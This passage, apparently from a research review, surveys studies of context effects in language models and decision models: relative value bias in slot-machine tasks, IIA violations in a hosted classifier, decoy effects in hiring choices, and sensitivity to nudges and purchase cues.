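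Language models allow a sharper test, because the experimenter can put every past payoff in the prompt. In *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2025) gave five tasks from human studies to four models available in early 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, a preview version of GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. The options were slot machines labeled with letters. After each choice in the learning phase, the researchers added the payoff of every machine offered to the prompt. The models then chose between all possible pairs of machines without further feedback.

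There were two versions of the prompt. One listed the payoffs neutrally, and the other also compared the payoffs from each round. The comparisons added no information, since a reader could work them out from the payoffs. Averages over all four models and five tasks, from 1,200 runs, were as follows:

| | Payoffs only | Comparisons added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct choices while learning | 75% | 82% |
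| Correct choices after regrouping | 77% | 73% |
| Chose the option that had done better in its own group, after regrouping | 70% | 83% |

Relative values helped the models choose within the original groups but hurt their choices afterwards, as in people. Hayes and colleagues compared the last row with the choices of a perfect reward maximizer in each task. In two of the five tasks with the neutral prompt, and in four with the comparisons, the models were significantly biased toward options that had done better in their own group.

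When the prompt included comparisons, every model except GPT-4 strongly preferred a machine that paid $18 on average to one that paid $33, because the $18 machine had been the better one in its original pair and the $33 machine had been the worse one in its pair. GPT-4 had the highest overall accuracy after the machines were regrouped, at 85%, but in a simpler version with two pairs it chose a $21 machine over an $18 machine in only one of 57 runs. About half of those runs used the neutral prompt.

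To describe these choices, Hayes and colleagues fitted a learning rule that mixes two range-coded values:

value = (1 − ω) × position in the range of all payoffs so far + ω × position in the range of the current round

The recent paper *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data* uses the same kind of mixture to model human learning. The average weight ω on the current round was 0.11 with the neutral prompt and 0.26 with comparisons. Even a small weight matters when payoffs are close. If payoffs run from $12 to $39, the $18 machine is at 0.22 on the overall scale and the $21 machine is at 0.33. If the $18 machine is always the best option in its rounds and the $21 machine is always the worst in its own, a weight of 0.11 gives them values of 0.31 and 0.30, so the lower-paying machine is valued slightly more. The weight would have to exceed about 0.36 for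 the $18 machine to be valued above the $33 one.

Hayes and colleagues also examined the hidden activations of Gemma 7B, a model without any fine-tuning for chat. They recorded the 3,072 units in its final hidden layer just before each answer and tested whether each unit tracked the difference between the two machines' actual payoffs or their relative ones. With the neutral prompt, 19% of the units tracked the actual difference and 3% tracked the relative one. With the comparison prompt, 2% tracked the actual difference and 72% tracked the relative one. The bias therefore does not require training on human feedback. But the final layer prepares the model's answer, and under the comparison prompt Gemma chose the machine with the higher relative value 91% of the time. Activity related to that choice would track relative value wherever in the network the bias arose. Recordings from earlier layers,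 made while the model processes each round, would show more about how it encodes the payoffs.

### What kind of capacity could be missing

A model with the full record in its prompt does not lack storage, but it might still lack the ability to process the record, since it had to name a machine without explaining why and could not write out any calculations. Averaging the payoffs of two machines would involve about 30 numbers. But the model could have chosen correctly between the $18 and $33 machines by comparing a single payoff from each, because their payoffs varied by only about $1 from round to round. Even for the $18 and $21 machines, this comparison would give the right answer about 98% of the time.

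Hayes and colleagues add that GPT-4, the most advanced of the four models, had the strongest bias overall, and suggest that the bias may grow with capacity up to a point. Four models that differ in training as well as size are too few to establish a trend, but the result makes it hard to argue that the bias comes from a network being too small.

*Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier study of GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B, found that the bias also nearly disappeared when the models were prompted to estimate the expected payoffs before choosing. The models could evidently find and use the actual payoffs, but by default they relied on something else.

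A model may compare the payoffs as it reads each round and later use the stored results. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) describes something similar in a small-scale setting. A transformer, the type of network behind these language models, learned to solve planning tasks by saving intermediate results at earlier positions in its input and retrieving them when it had to decide. If a language model saves which machine won each round, it will rate a machine with 15 wins above one with 15 losses, whatever they paid. No one has yet shown that the models in Hayes and colleagues' study work this way. They may also have learned to choose this way from human writing.

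Language models can also disregard payoffs in tasks that are too easy for capacity to matter. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), models chose repeatedly among three options, each with a fixed payoff, so trying each once was enough to find the best. Changing only the options' names moved the models from nearly the best possible performance to nearly the worst, and changes to the prompt could steer them back toward exploring.

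No published study appears to have repeated the slot-machine tasks on models from late 2026. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which should help in the same way as asking for estimates. The risk is probably greatest when an agent must choose quickly from a log in which the same few options always appear together. Hayes and colleagues conclude that adding comparisons to such a log is useful if the options will stay in those groups, but harmful if the agent will later see them in new groups.

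## Artificial networks that score options separately or together

The language models in the slot-machine tasks received every machine's payoffs in one prompt, so they could evaluate each machine relative to its partner. Designers can prevent this by building a separate scorer, which computes each option's score without using information about the others and then applies softmax. No score depends on the rest of the menu, so IIA holds exactly.

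If a network scores each option separately, a third option cannot change the odds between the first two, however small the network is. This would hold even if the network could output only the scores 0, 1 and 2, although many options would then get the same score.

A joint scorer takes all the options as input together. *Learning Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2019) describes two ways to build one. The first starts with an option's own score and adds a number for each other option on the menu. In the paper's example, option a scores 1.1 and option b 0.8 when the third option is c, but a scores 0.7 and b 0.9 when the third option is d, so replacing c with d reverses the preference. The second averages the descriptions of all the options on the menu and scores each option using that average. A joint scorer can violate IIA but does not have to, because training could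 make each option's score independent of the other options.

### What a transformer divides by

Transformers contain two operations that resemble divisive normalization. Layer normalization rescales the activity at one token (a word or part of a word):

y_i = (x_i − m) / √(v + ε)

Here x_i is the activity of one unit at that token, m and v are the mean and variance across all the units there, and ε is a tiny constant. The divisor therefore measures the spread of activity at a single token. If options A and B occupy different tokens, B affects A's divisor only if an earlier operation has carried information from B's token to A's.

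Attention carries that information. The weight that token i gives to token j is

w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where q_i · k_j measures how well the two tokens match, d is the length of the vectors q and k, and the sum covers every token that i can see. Adding an option adds terms to the sum and lowers the weights on the tokens already there. But the weights depend on how relevant the tokens are to each other, which need not have anything to do with how good the options are. If a token matches two options equally and ignores everything else, each gets a weight of a half. A third equally good match lowers the weights to a third, whether that option is worth $1 or $1,000. Later layers can then use the information to raise or lower any option's score, whereas under divisive normalization a more valuable rival always shrinks the responses to the other options.

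A language model most closely resembles the formula from the monkey recordings at the last step, when it outputs its choice. The activity at the last token holds information about all the options, and layer normalization usually divides this activity by a measure of its overall size just before the model computes its final scores. If another option adds activity unrelated to A or B, the divisor grows and the gap between the scores of A and B shrinks, which changes the odds of choosing one over the other. But this divisor need not grow with the value of the options, and training can adjust the earlier layers to compensate.

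### A test of 299,463 calls

Jev is a decision model, a network that takes a question and a list of possible answers and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. TypeSafe AI released it in early access in September 2026. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), the company trains it so that answers given a probability of 80% are correct about 80% of the time. A developer might send a message to a human whenever the top answer's probability is below 70%. This rule works reliably only if the probability does not depend on which other answers the developer listed.

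Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested this in a preregistered study with 299,463 calls to Jev. Jev matched messages to one of 77 banking requests or one of 150 more general requests, or sorted news articles into four topics. For each text, the researchers took the correct label (A) and the wrong label that had received the highest average probability in an earlier run (B), then added a third label. The main analyses cover the 647 texts whose classification was uncertain, meaning that Jev gave both A and B a probability of at least 5%.

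The researchers measured the log-odds, L = ln(P(A) / P(B)), in nats. L is zero when the two labels are equally likely and rises by 0.69 when the odds double. Under IIA, adding a third label leaves L unchanged. Since Jev rounds its probabilities to the nearest percentage point and sometimes returns zero, the researchers added 0.005 to each probability before taking the logarithm. They also averaged over both orders of A and B to cancel any preference for a position.

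Jev often gives slightly different answers to identical calls, so L would appear to move even if the third label did nothing. To correct for this, Rajput and colleagues ran every menu twice and calculated, for each text,

(shift in L)² − (r₂² + r₃²) / 2

where r₂ is the difference between the two runs with two labels, and r₃ is the difference between the two runs with three. A shift contains the random error of one two-label measurement and one three-label measurement. Each repeat difference contains the error of two measurements of the same kind, so half the sum of their squares equals, on average, the part of the squared shift that comes from noise. The square root of the average over all texts is then the typical size of the real shift. For example, a real shift of 0.30 with noise of 0.15 would look like 0.34 before the correction.

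The table below shows the results for the two sets of requests. The last column averages over texts that list the new label last, and a positive number means a move toward the right answer.

| Added label | Typical shift (nats) | Average direction (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From an unrelated subject | 0.20 to 0.23 | +0.05 |
| Random label from the same set | 0.20 to 0.21 | +0.03 |
| Similar to the right answer | 0.26 to 0.31 | +0.01 |
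| Similar to the rival | 0.24 to 0.32 | +0.10 |
| Paraphrase of the rival | 0.43 to 0.52 | +0.36 |

The noise in the same comparisons was 0.15 to 0.17, and all ten shifts were statistically significant. Even an unrelated news topic, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically multiplied or divided the odds by about 1.2. Its effects averaged close to zero, so it must have helped the right answer on some texts and hurt it on others. Most decisions stayed the same, however. Adding one label that wasn't a paraphrase changed Jev's top answer for 5% to 6% of the banking messages, while repeating an identical call changed it for 1%.

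Rajput and colleagues conclude that the pattern is similarity rather than attraction, because a label resembling the rival took probability from the rival, whereas attraction would have helped it. This fits the table, but when the new label came first in the list, one resembling the right answer moved the odds toward that answer by 0.10, as attraction would. None of the added labels was a decoy like the third car or the third beer. The researchers left dominated decoys, compromise effects and tests of regularity to future work.

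### Paraphrases and long lists

The paraphrase test is a version of the red bus and blue bus problem. These are the average probabilities before and after the researchers added a paraphrase of the rival, with two predictions:

| | Right answer | Rival | Paraphrase of the rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 65.6% | 34.4% | |
| After | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |
| Predicted if IIA holds and both wordings score the same | 49% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
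| Predicted if the two wordings split the rival's share | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |

Jev clearly violated IIA here, but the violation was appropriate, because listing a wrong answer twice should not lower a classifier's confidence in the right one. Jev left the right answer's share almost unchanged, although it did not treat the two wordings of the wrong answer as equivalent.

Longer lists caused larger shifts. As the researchers added unrelated labels, the typical shift rose from 0.26 nats with 4 options to 0.68 with 32 and 1.02 with 255. A shift of 1 nat moves a 70% probability to 46% or 86%, depending on its direction. Adding related labels caused a smaller shift, 0.80 nats with 255 options. Accuracy fell much less, from 85% with two options to 81% with 255 when the added labels were unrelated and 84% when they were related.

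The cause of the growth is unclear. Even 128 other questions in the same call made almost no difference, so the shifts seem to come from the other options rather than from the extra text alone. But Jev evaluates each question independently, so this result provides little evidence about whether a heavier workload would affect it. Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) add in *Consider, Then Choose* that when there are many options, Jev scores them independently before making an explicit choice, and that TypeSafe has not disclosed how. The longest lists may therefore have tested a different procedure from the shortest ones.

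### Same size, different scoring

Rajput and colleagues repeated the main tests on two networks with about 4 billion parameters each. They describe Kev-4B as a separate scorer. The other network, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, is a language model that was given all the labels in one prompt, and the researchers used the probability it gave to each label's name. Accuracy here is lower than in the figures above because it covers only texts where Jev was uncertain.

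| | Jev | Kev-4B | Qwen prompt readout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical shift from one added label (nats) | 0.20 to 0.52 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.70 to 1.10 |
| Accuracy with 2 options | 72.9% | 74.7% | 54.9% |
| Accuracy with 255 options, unrelated labels | 62.7% | 57.8% | 49.7% |
| Accuracy with 255 options, related labels | 67.8% | 59.2% | 51.0% |

The Qwen model and Kev-4B are about the same size, but context affected the Qwen model more than 20 times as much. The way the networks score options readily explains this difference, which limited capacity does not easily explain. The Qwen model had no special training for such decisions, which may explain some of its instability, but not why context affected Kev-4B so little.

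Kev-4B may not be a separate scorer. The order of the options cannot affect a network that scores each one separately, yet Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, found that Kev-4B's answer changed between the two orderings in 17.7% of pairs. Huang and colleagues found order effects in the larger Kev-9B too. In Rajput and colleagues' tests, though, Kev-4B behaved almost exactly as a separate scorer should, including making the red-bus mistake. The rival and its paraphrase together took a much larger share from the right answer than the rival had taken alone. The three teams may have used different versions or settings.

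Kev-4B matched Jev with two options but fell behind on long lists. When a model scores each label separately, every extra label is another chance to overrate something irrelevant. If each of 253 extra labels had an independent 0.1% chance of outscoring the right one, at least one would outscore it 22% of the time. A model that scores labels together could learn to spot those that do not belong with the others.

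Jev can also score labels separately if a developer asks it one yes-or-no question per label and picks the label with the highest probability of "yes". This method almost completely removed the dependence on the menu, with typical shifts below 0.02. But it was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than asking Jev to choose from the same list, and with 128 labels its accuracy was 69% instead of 85%.

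### Does separate scoring have to cost accuracy?

Huang and colleagues found that two general language models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B, also lost accuracy when they scored options separately. Scoring each option alone gave an average accuracy of 63.3%. Using those scores to make a shortlist, and then letting the model compare the shortlisted options, raised it to 69.0%. Irrelevant options again affected the answers. When the researchers shuffled only the options outside Qwen3-8B's top three, 15.3% of its answers changed.

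However, nobody had trained these two models to choose by scoring options one at a time. Stekel (2026), in *Joint or Per-Option?*, compared the two methods more fairly by training small networks (32 million parameters) both ways on the same examples. With roughly equal computation, the separate scorers did better by 2.8 points on a scale where chance is 0 and perfect is 100. This advantage was not significant on unfamiliar tasks, and it appeared only when training started from a network that had already learned to rate one document at a time. When training started from an ordinary text encoder, there was no detectable difference. Separate scoring did not reduce accuracy in this experiment, but it needed 5 to 13 times as many passes through the network because it reread the text for every option.

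Joint reading takes less computation, so designers have a reason to prefer it when computation is limited. Liu and colleagues tested a less computationally demanding way to keep the options separate. In their network, the tokens of each option can attend to the question but not to the other options, and all the options are processed in one pass. Training a network this way gave the same average accuracy as ordinary joint reading, 67.9%, and the order of the options no longer mattered. Imposing the restriction on a network already trained without it lowered accuracy by 1.1 points.

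This design can still violate IIA. A final token attends to all the options and produces a vector q, and each option's score depends on how closely its own vector matches q. Adding a third option can change q, and therefore the odds between the first two, regardless of the order of the options. IIA would hold if the final token could attend only to the question.

### Beyond one product

The main study covers one version of one product, but another model shows similar behavior. *Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R, 2026) tested Laya, an open decision model whose options can attend to one another. Each time the list of options doubled in length, the right answer's score rose by 0.24 to 2.07 nats relative to a fixed rival's. These figures are not directly comparable with Jev's because they describe scores before Laya divides them by a "temperature" and applies softmax.

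A design can also break IIA by changing the temperature with the number of options. The released version of Laya divides scores by 1.91 when there are two options and by 1 when there are six to ten. A score gap of 2 therefore means odds of about 2.8 to 1 with two options and 7.4 to 1 with six to ten. This step would make even a network that scores options separately violate IIA, and it works like the menu-dependent price in Steverson and colleagues' model. Khan and colleagues undid the division before measuring the gap, so it does not explain their result.

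Laya also chose between the right answer and each rival in pairs. The right answer beat all its rivals about as often as Laya chose it from the full list (within 4.7 points). But the probabilities implied by the pairs differed from those on the full list by 9 to 23 points on average. As with Jev, the menu affected the model's confidence much more than its choice.

A more serious limitation is that these tasks have right answers, and the list of labels can give information about what each label means. "Card problem" is a good label for a message about a declined payment if the only alternative is "transfer problem". It is worse if "declined payment" is also on the list, because whoever wrote the list presumably wants the more specific label. Adding cocoa to a menu gives no such information to someone who prefers tea to coffee. The shift of 0.2 nats from an unrelated news topic is harder to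 justify, since the topic gives little information about what the banking labels mean.

There is less evidence about preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested whether language models followed six rules of rational choice when choosing between investment portfolios, and they followed IIA least well. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example from a survey question about the importance of family. Removing the answer "not at all important", which had a low probability, could lower the odds of "very important" over "not very important" from 12:1 to 5:1.

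### Networks built to reproduce human context effects

Some researchers design joint scorers specifically to predict people's context-dependent choices. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, write the score of option A on menu M as

u_A(M) = v_A + Σ_B v_A(B) + Σ_{B,C} v_A(B, C) + …

Here v_A is A's own score, v_A(B) is the change when B is also on the menu, and v_A(B, C) is a further change when B and C are both on it. The sums run over the other options on the menu. If every term after the first is zero, the model satisfies IIA. A decoy adds a positive term to the target's score, a similar option adds a negative one, and two extreme options together add a positive term to the score of the option between them. Each layer of DeepHalo lets interactions include one more option, so its designers can limit how complicated the context effects are by choosing the number of layers.

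A joint scorer with a final softmax can represent any pattern of choices in which every probability is above zero, because each score can be set to the logarithm of the desired probability. It can therefore learn an attraction effect, its reversal or IIA from suitable data, so its fit to human choices does not explain why people make them.

*Consideration Circuits* examines how hard it is to produce one of these patterns, an extreme version of the compromise effect in which option 3 must lose to option 1 and to option 2 in pairs but win when all three are available. No random utility model can do this reliably. By regularity, option 3 cannot be chosen more often from the full menu than from a pair, so the model must give the required answer a probability of at most 50% on at least one menu, or at most 41% if the model is a single softmax.

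Circuits of linked softmax units can get as close to perfect as desired, but only with large weights. Cutting the error from 10% to 1% requires weights roughly 20 times as large with two stages of units, but only about twice as large with three. In these circuits, a tight limit on the weights makes the compromise pattern harder to produce, which is the opposite of what one would expect if limited capacity made context-dependent choice unavoidable.

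## Decoys and purchase cues given to language models

Since 2023, researchers have tested general-purpose language models with decoys like the third beer. More recent experiments keep the options the same and change how the choice is presented, for example by adding a sentence about why the customer is shopping.

### Phones and job candidates

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) asked models to choose among phones, frying pans, cars or homes, each with a price and a quality rating. Their score is the target's share with a decoy minus its share without one, so a positive score violates regularity. They compared models before and after instruction tuning. Before it, a model has only been pretrained to predict words in a very large body of text. Instruction tuning then trains the model on examples of instructions with good answers.

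| Model | Score when the target is the expensive product | Score when the target is the cheap product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3, before tuning | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), after tuning | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5, before tuning | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5, after tuning | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B, before tuning | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, after tuning | 0.24 | −0.03 |

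Scores were mostly higher after tuning, but only three of the six scores for tuned models are positive. Some of the negative scores have little to do with decoys. The untuned GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time. The researchers used every possible order, so the target came last on half of the two-option menus and a third of the three-option menus. Always picking the last option would therefore give a score of 1/3 − 1/2, or −0.17. Flan-T5 chose the expensive product nearly every time without a decoy, so a decoy could not make that product more popular, and the model sometimes switched to the decoy, which cost even more. A model has to respond to prices and ratings before a decoy can affect it, so some of the increase after tuning may only mean that the models had started to use this information.

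GPT-4 scored 0.38 when the decoy favored the expensive product and 0.05 when it favored the cheap one. A strong initial preference for the cheap product could explain the difference, because a decoy could then increase that preference only slightly.

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as recruiters for six jobs. In one example, the first candidate for a nursing job, the target, had 3 years of experience in clinical decision-making and 6 in patient care, and the second had 6 and 3. The decoy had 2 and 5, which is worse than the target on both but better than the second candidate on patient care. Adding a decoy raised the target's share in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and job. The exception was GPT-4 choosing a mechanical engineer, but an effect appeared there too when the decoy had the same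 degree as the target.

The researchers then tried every combination of qualifications for the decoy. Decoys that were worse than both other candidates had little influence, as in Castillo's experiment with people. GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect, since an extreme third candidate made it more likely to choose the most balanced one. Phantom decoys, who were better than the target but had no work permit, tended to raise the target's share, though less consistently. This increase matches Pettibone and Wedell's results with people but not the model by Howes and colleagues, so sensible inference is unlikely to explain it.

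The candidates' gender also affected the choice, although it was irrelevant. When the researchers indicated gender with "his" or "her", GPT-3.5 favored the target only if the decoy shared the target's gender. Normalization formulas that use only the qualifications cannot explain this result, but it makes sense if the effect depends on how readily the model compares two candidates.

The two qualifications were equally important according to the prompt, so the two main candidates for the nursing job were tied and choosing either was no mistake. The decoy only broke the tie. This could still be unfair, because an applicant could gain an advantage by submitting a second, weaker CV under another name. Valkanova and Yordanov tried adding a warning that explained the effect, gave an example and recommended ways to avoid it. The warning did not significantly reduce the average effect in either model,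 although with only six jobs the test could have missed a moderate improvement. With GPT-4, the warning removed or reversed the effect for two jobs and slightly strengthened it for the others.

Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, found similarity, attraction and compromise effects in several GPT models, and a repulsion effect, in which a decoy makes the models choose the target less often. They report only the direction of the effects. The models remained sensitive to context when the researchers asked for suggestions or lists of pros and cons instead of a decision. By contrast, Rajput and colleagues found a similarity effect rather than an attraction effect in Jev.

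### Defaults and suggestions

A nudge steers choices by changing how options are presented, without removing any option. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) compared 14 language models with people who had played the same game in an earlier study. Each round offered several baskets containing different amounts of several prizes, some worth more than others. The amounts were hidden in a table, and players spent points to reveal them one at a time before choosing a basket.

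One nudge offered a default basket at the start, which the player could accept or decline. People chose this basket 51% of the time when it was not offered as a default and 88% of the time when it was. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini accepted the default every time. This did little harm to their scores, because the default was the basket with the most prizes and was often a good choice. With a default, people earned 175 points on average and nearly all the models earned between 175 and 179, so points alone would not distinguish the models that accepted every default from people, who were more selective.

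The suggested baskets were random, so following them too readily brought no such benefit. People accepted 35% of the suggestions made at the start of a round and 25% of those made after they had provisionally chosen a basket. Many models accepted between 42% and 77% of the later suggestions, while o3 Mini accepted 7%. Most models earned less than people in this version, though several of them also earned less without suggestions.

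In a third version, revealing each amount for one randomly chosen prize takes 1 point instead of 3. People almost always began with this prize when it was also the most valuable, and 57% of the time when it was not. In the latter case, most of the models began with it 83% to 100% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a mistake, since revealing those amounts really did take fewer points.

The strongest reasoning models in the study, o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, had responses to these nudges that were closer to people's and did not differ significantly from them. Cherep and colleagues also varied how much some models reasoned before each step. GPT-5 accepted 99% of defaults with minimal reasoning, but with a medium amount it accepted fewer than people did. More reasoning also made it less likely to follow early suggestions. There were exceptions to this pattern. For example, Gemini 2.5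 Pro became more likely to start with the cheaper information when it was not the most useful.

This is some of the best evidence that limited computation can make a language model sensitive to how a choice is presented. It fits the weaker sense of "unavoidable", in which a chooser can avoid context dependence only by using more resources. In the default game, GPT-5's medium reasoning cost about 100 times as much as its minimal reasoning. But the result concerns recommendations and the cost of information, and it may not carry over to decoys.

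### A treat or a replacement

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, ran a much larger experiment, with about 140,000 product choices and 12 models. They wanted to know whether models respond to context in the way described by a recent theory of human choice, which Shleifer helped to develop. According to this theory, a person first matches a decision to a familiar category, such as buying a treat or replacing something ordinary. The category then determines how much price and quality count. The value of a product is

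u = α_Q q − α_P p

where q is its quality, p is its price, and α_Q and α_P are the weights that the person gives to each.

Suppose a fancy jam is 20 points better than a standard one and costs $4 more. Someone who values each point of quality at 25 cents will buy the fancy jam, because the extra quality is worth $5 to them. If the same person values each point at 15 cents, the extra quality is worth only $3, so they will buy the standard jam. The theory predicts that thinking of jam as a treat raises α_Q relative to α_P.

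The researchers used 100 kinds of product, each in five versions of increasing price and quality. Every menu had two neighboring versions, one standard and one premium. Before the question came a neutral sentence, either alone or with a cue that suggested a treat or a routine purchase. These were the cues for a chef's knife, in shortened form:

| Type of cue | Treat | Routine purchase |
| --- | --- | --- |
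| Reason for shopping | Curious about knives and considering an upgrade | Replacing a worn-out knife without overpaying |
| Store | A specialist page with staff picks and notes on quality | A comparison page sorted by price |
| Payment | A gift card from a birthday | Money from a checking account |
| Justification | A reward after a demanding project | An ordinary, practical purchase |
| Focus | How the knife would feel to use | How to complete the purchase and what to compare |

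All 12 models chose the premium version more often with the treat cues than with the routine cues, and on average they were more than twice as likely to choose it. Justification had the largest effect, making the premium version about 3.5 times as popular, while payment made it about 1.4 times as popular. Without a cue, the models chose much as they did with the treat cues, so most of the gap came from the routine cues pushing them toward the standard version.

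The change in choices matches what researchers have found in people, but it does not show that the cues changed the weights on price and quality. A cue could simply add a fixed bonus to the premium version. To find out, Sun and colleagues varied the price and quality of the premium versions and fitted equations of the form

log-odds of premium = β_H H + β_R log r + β_HR H log r + other terms

where H is 1 for a treat cue and 0 for a routine one. In one analysis, r is the premium version's price as a multiple of its original price. In the other, it is the ratio of the two versions' quality scores. A fixed bonus would show up in β_H. A change in how strongly the model responds to price or quality would show up in β_HR, which should be positive in both analyses if a treat cue makes price matter less and quality matter more.

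Ten of the models provided the probabilities needed for this test, giving 50 combinations of model and cue. Both changes went in the predicted direction in 26% of them, close to the 25% expected if each direction were random. Both went in the opposite direction in 12%. In the remaining 62%, sensitivity to price and quality rose together or fell together. The models were not choosing at random, however, since doubling the premium version's relative price made them choose it 15 percentage points less often, and doubling its relative quality made them choose it 44 points more often.

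The test is somewhat stricter than the theory, which concerns the ratio of the two weights. Suppose a treat cue raises a model's sensitivity to price by half and doubles its sensitivity to quality. Quality now counts for a third more relative to price, as predicted, but the result fails the test on price. Some of the 62% could be cases like this, where the cue also made the model's choices more decisive overall. Still, no model followed the predicted pattern for all five cues, and none of the ten followed it for the cue about the reason for shopping.

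The evidence is better for the first half of the theory, in which context determines the category. In one test, the researchers put eight other shopping problems, with cues but no answers, before a question without a cue. Models chose the premium version 49% of the time when all eight problems were about routine purchases and 74% of the time when all eight were about treats. Cues also had the most influence on products that were neither obvious treats nor obvious necessities, and on choices where the model was unsure without a cue. A fixed bonus would also change choices most when the model was unsure, but it would change the log-odds by the same amount every time. The log-odds actually changed less when the model was more certain.

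### Larger models and longer reasoning

If limited capacity caused these effects, they should shrink as models get larger or reason for longer. Sun and colleagues tested both predictions. Among four Qwen 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the two largest were less sensitive to the cues than the two smallest. But among three Gemma 3 models, the 27-billion-parameter model was about three times as sensitive as the 4-billion-parameter model. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are much more capable and reasoned before answering, but they were more sensitive on average than the largest Qwen model.

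The four Qwen models could also answer with or without reasoning. Reasoning did not reduce the effect of the cues on choices in any of them, and it significantly increased the effect in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Reasoning made all four models change their sensitivity to price and quality as the theory predicts, but only when the cue stated what to focus on. Results with the other cues were inconsistent.

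This counts against a simple capacity account. The task was also easy for a language model, which only had to compare two prices and two short descriptions. The evidence on size is less clear because models differ in more than size. Sun and colleagues suggest that training a model to follow instructions, or to work out what a user is like, may cancel any consistency gained from a larger network. The comparison within each Qwen model avoids this problem because only the amount of reasoning changes.

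The results seem to conflict with those of Cherep and colleagues, who found that reasoning usually reduced the effect of nudges in their game. A likely reason is that the game had a right answer, so a model that reasons about a random suggestion can work out that another basket is probably worth more. This may also explain why estimating the payoffs first helped in the slot-machine tasks. But no calculation can show whether a shopper should buy the better knife, so a model that reasons for longer may find more reasons to follow the cue.

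### What an adviser can learn from a cue

The models may also be right to follow the cue. Each prompt ended with the shopper asking "Which option should I choose?", so the model was giving advice. A good salesperson would recommend different knives to someone who wants a reward and someone who wants a replacement without overpaying. Sun and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest it may explain why the most capable models were the most sensitive. On this account, a larger model is better at inferring what the shopper wants.

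The differences between cues fit this explanation. Sun and colleagues intended the cues not to mention price or quality, but the knife-replacement example mentions overpaying, and the store cues mention notes on quality and sorting by price. The payment cue had the smallest effect, and it probably gives the model the least information about what the shopper wants, because the shopper keeps any unspent money whether it is on a gift card or in a checking account. Its effect is harder to justify, though a birthday gift card may still suggest a treat. The eight earlier shopping problems could also have been informative if the model treated them as coming from the same shopper.

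The source of a cue also matters. A shopper's reason for buying is evidence about what the shopper wants, but a seller can put staff picks on a page regardless of what the customer needs. In the experiment, the shopper described the store in the prompt. An agent that browses for itself would read the seller's text directly, and sellers could easily steer it if it gave that text the same weight as the shopper's request.

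None of these cues is a decoy. The menu always had the same two products, so the experiment did not test IIA or regularity. Even a network that scored each product separately could show the same effects, because the cue would be part of its input for each product.

The evidence against the capacity account is about presentation, and there is much less evidence about decoys. Itzhak and colleagues compared Flan-T5 models with 3 and 11 billion parameters. The decoy effect was stronger in the larger model when the target was the cheap product and weaker when it was the expensive one. The weaker effect may only reflect the fact that the larger model almost always preferred the expensive product. A better test would offer a dominated third option to models of several sizes, with and without reasoning, and make the competitor slightly better than the target so that there is a right answer.

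### Learning the pattern from people

Language models may instead show context effects because they imitate people. Their training text describes people buying treats and looking for bargains, and includes marketing textbooks and papers about decoys. A model could learn these patterns even if it had plenty of capacity. Its context effects would then come from what people have written, even if people's own effects come from the limits of neurons.

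In that case, the effects should come mainly from pretraining, when models see most of this text. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this by swapping the instruction data of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They tuned each model three times on each set of instructions and measured 32 biases in the tuned models. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means no separation, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 and by instruction data 0.03.

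This qualifies the 2023 finding, because instruction tuning may mostly bring out tendencies already there. But both scores are low, so the models did not fall into sharply separate groups. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the result does not prove that the training text was responsible. A second comparison between Llama 2 and Mistral models of about the same size gave a similar pattern. The study did not reuse the decoy test.

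Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested imitation more directly by describing human behavior in the prompt. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B about two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchanged one to one. In one experiment, they also told the models that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, and gave similar examples. The models then tended to prefer Tenits too, but less so when doing so would have lost money.

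In a second experiment, the models were told that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This choice is no evidence of which currency people like, since anyone who valued the two equally would take the larger amount. The models still favored the chosen currency about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o's explanations showed that it inferred a human preference for that currency every time. The mistake was avoidable, because these models can easily work out that 12 is more than 11.

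The other experiments concerned loss aversion, measured as the weight on a loss divided by the weight on an equal gain. A value of 1 means no loss aversion. The models decided whether to accept coin tosses in which they could win or lose money, after reading about either an invented experiment or a real research paper:

| What the prompt described | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 72B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented experiment with loss-averse people | 1.22 to 1.26 | 1.74 |
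| Invented experiment with gain-seeking people | 1.07 | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| Abstract of a paper that estimated 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Abstract of a paper that estimated 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

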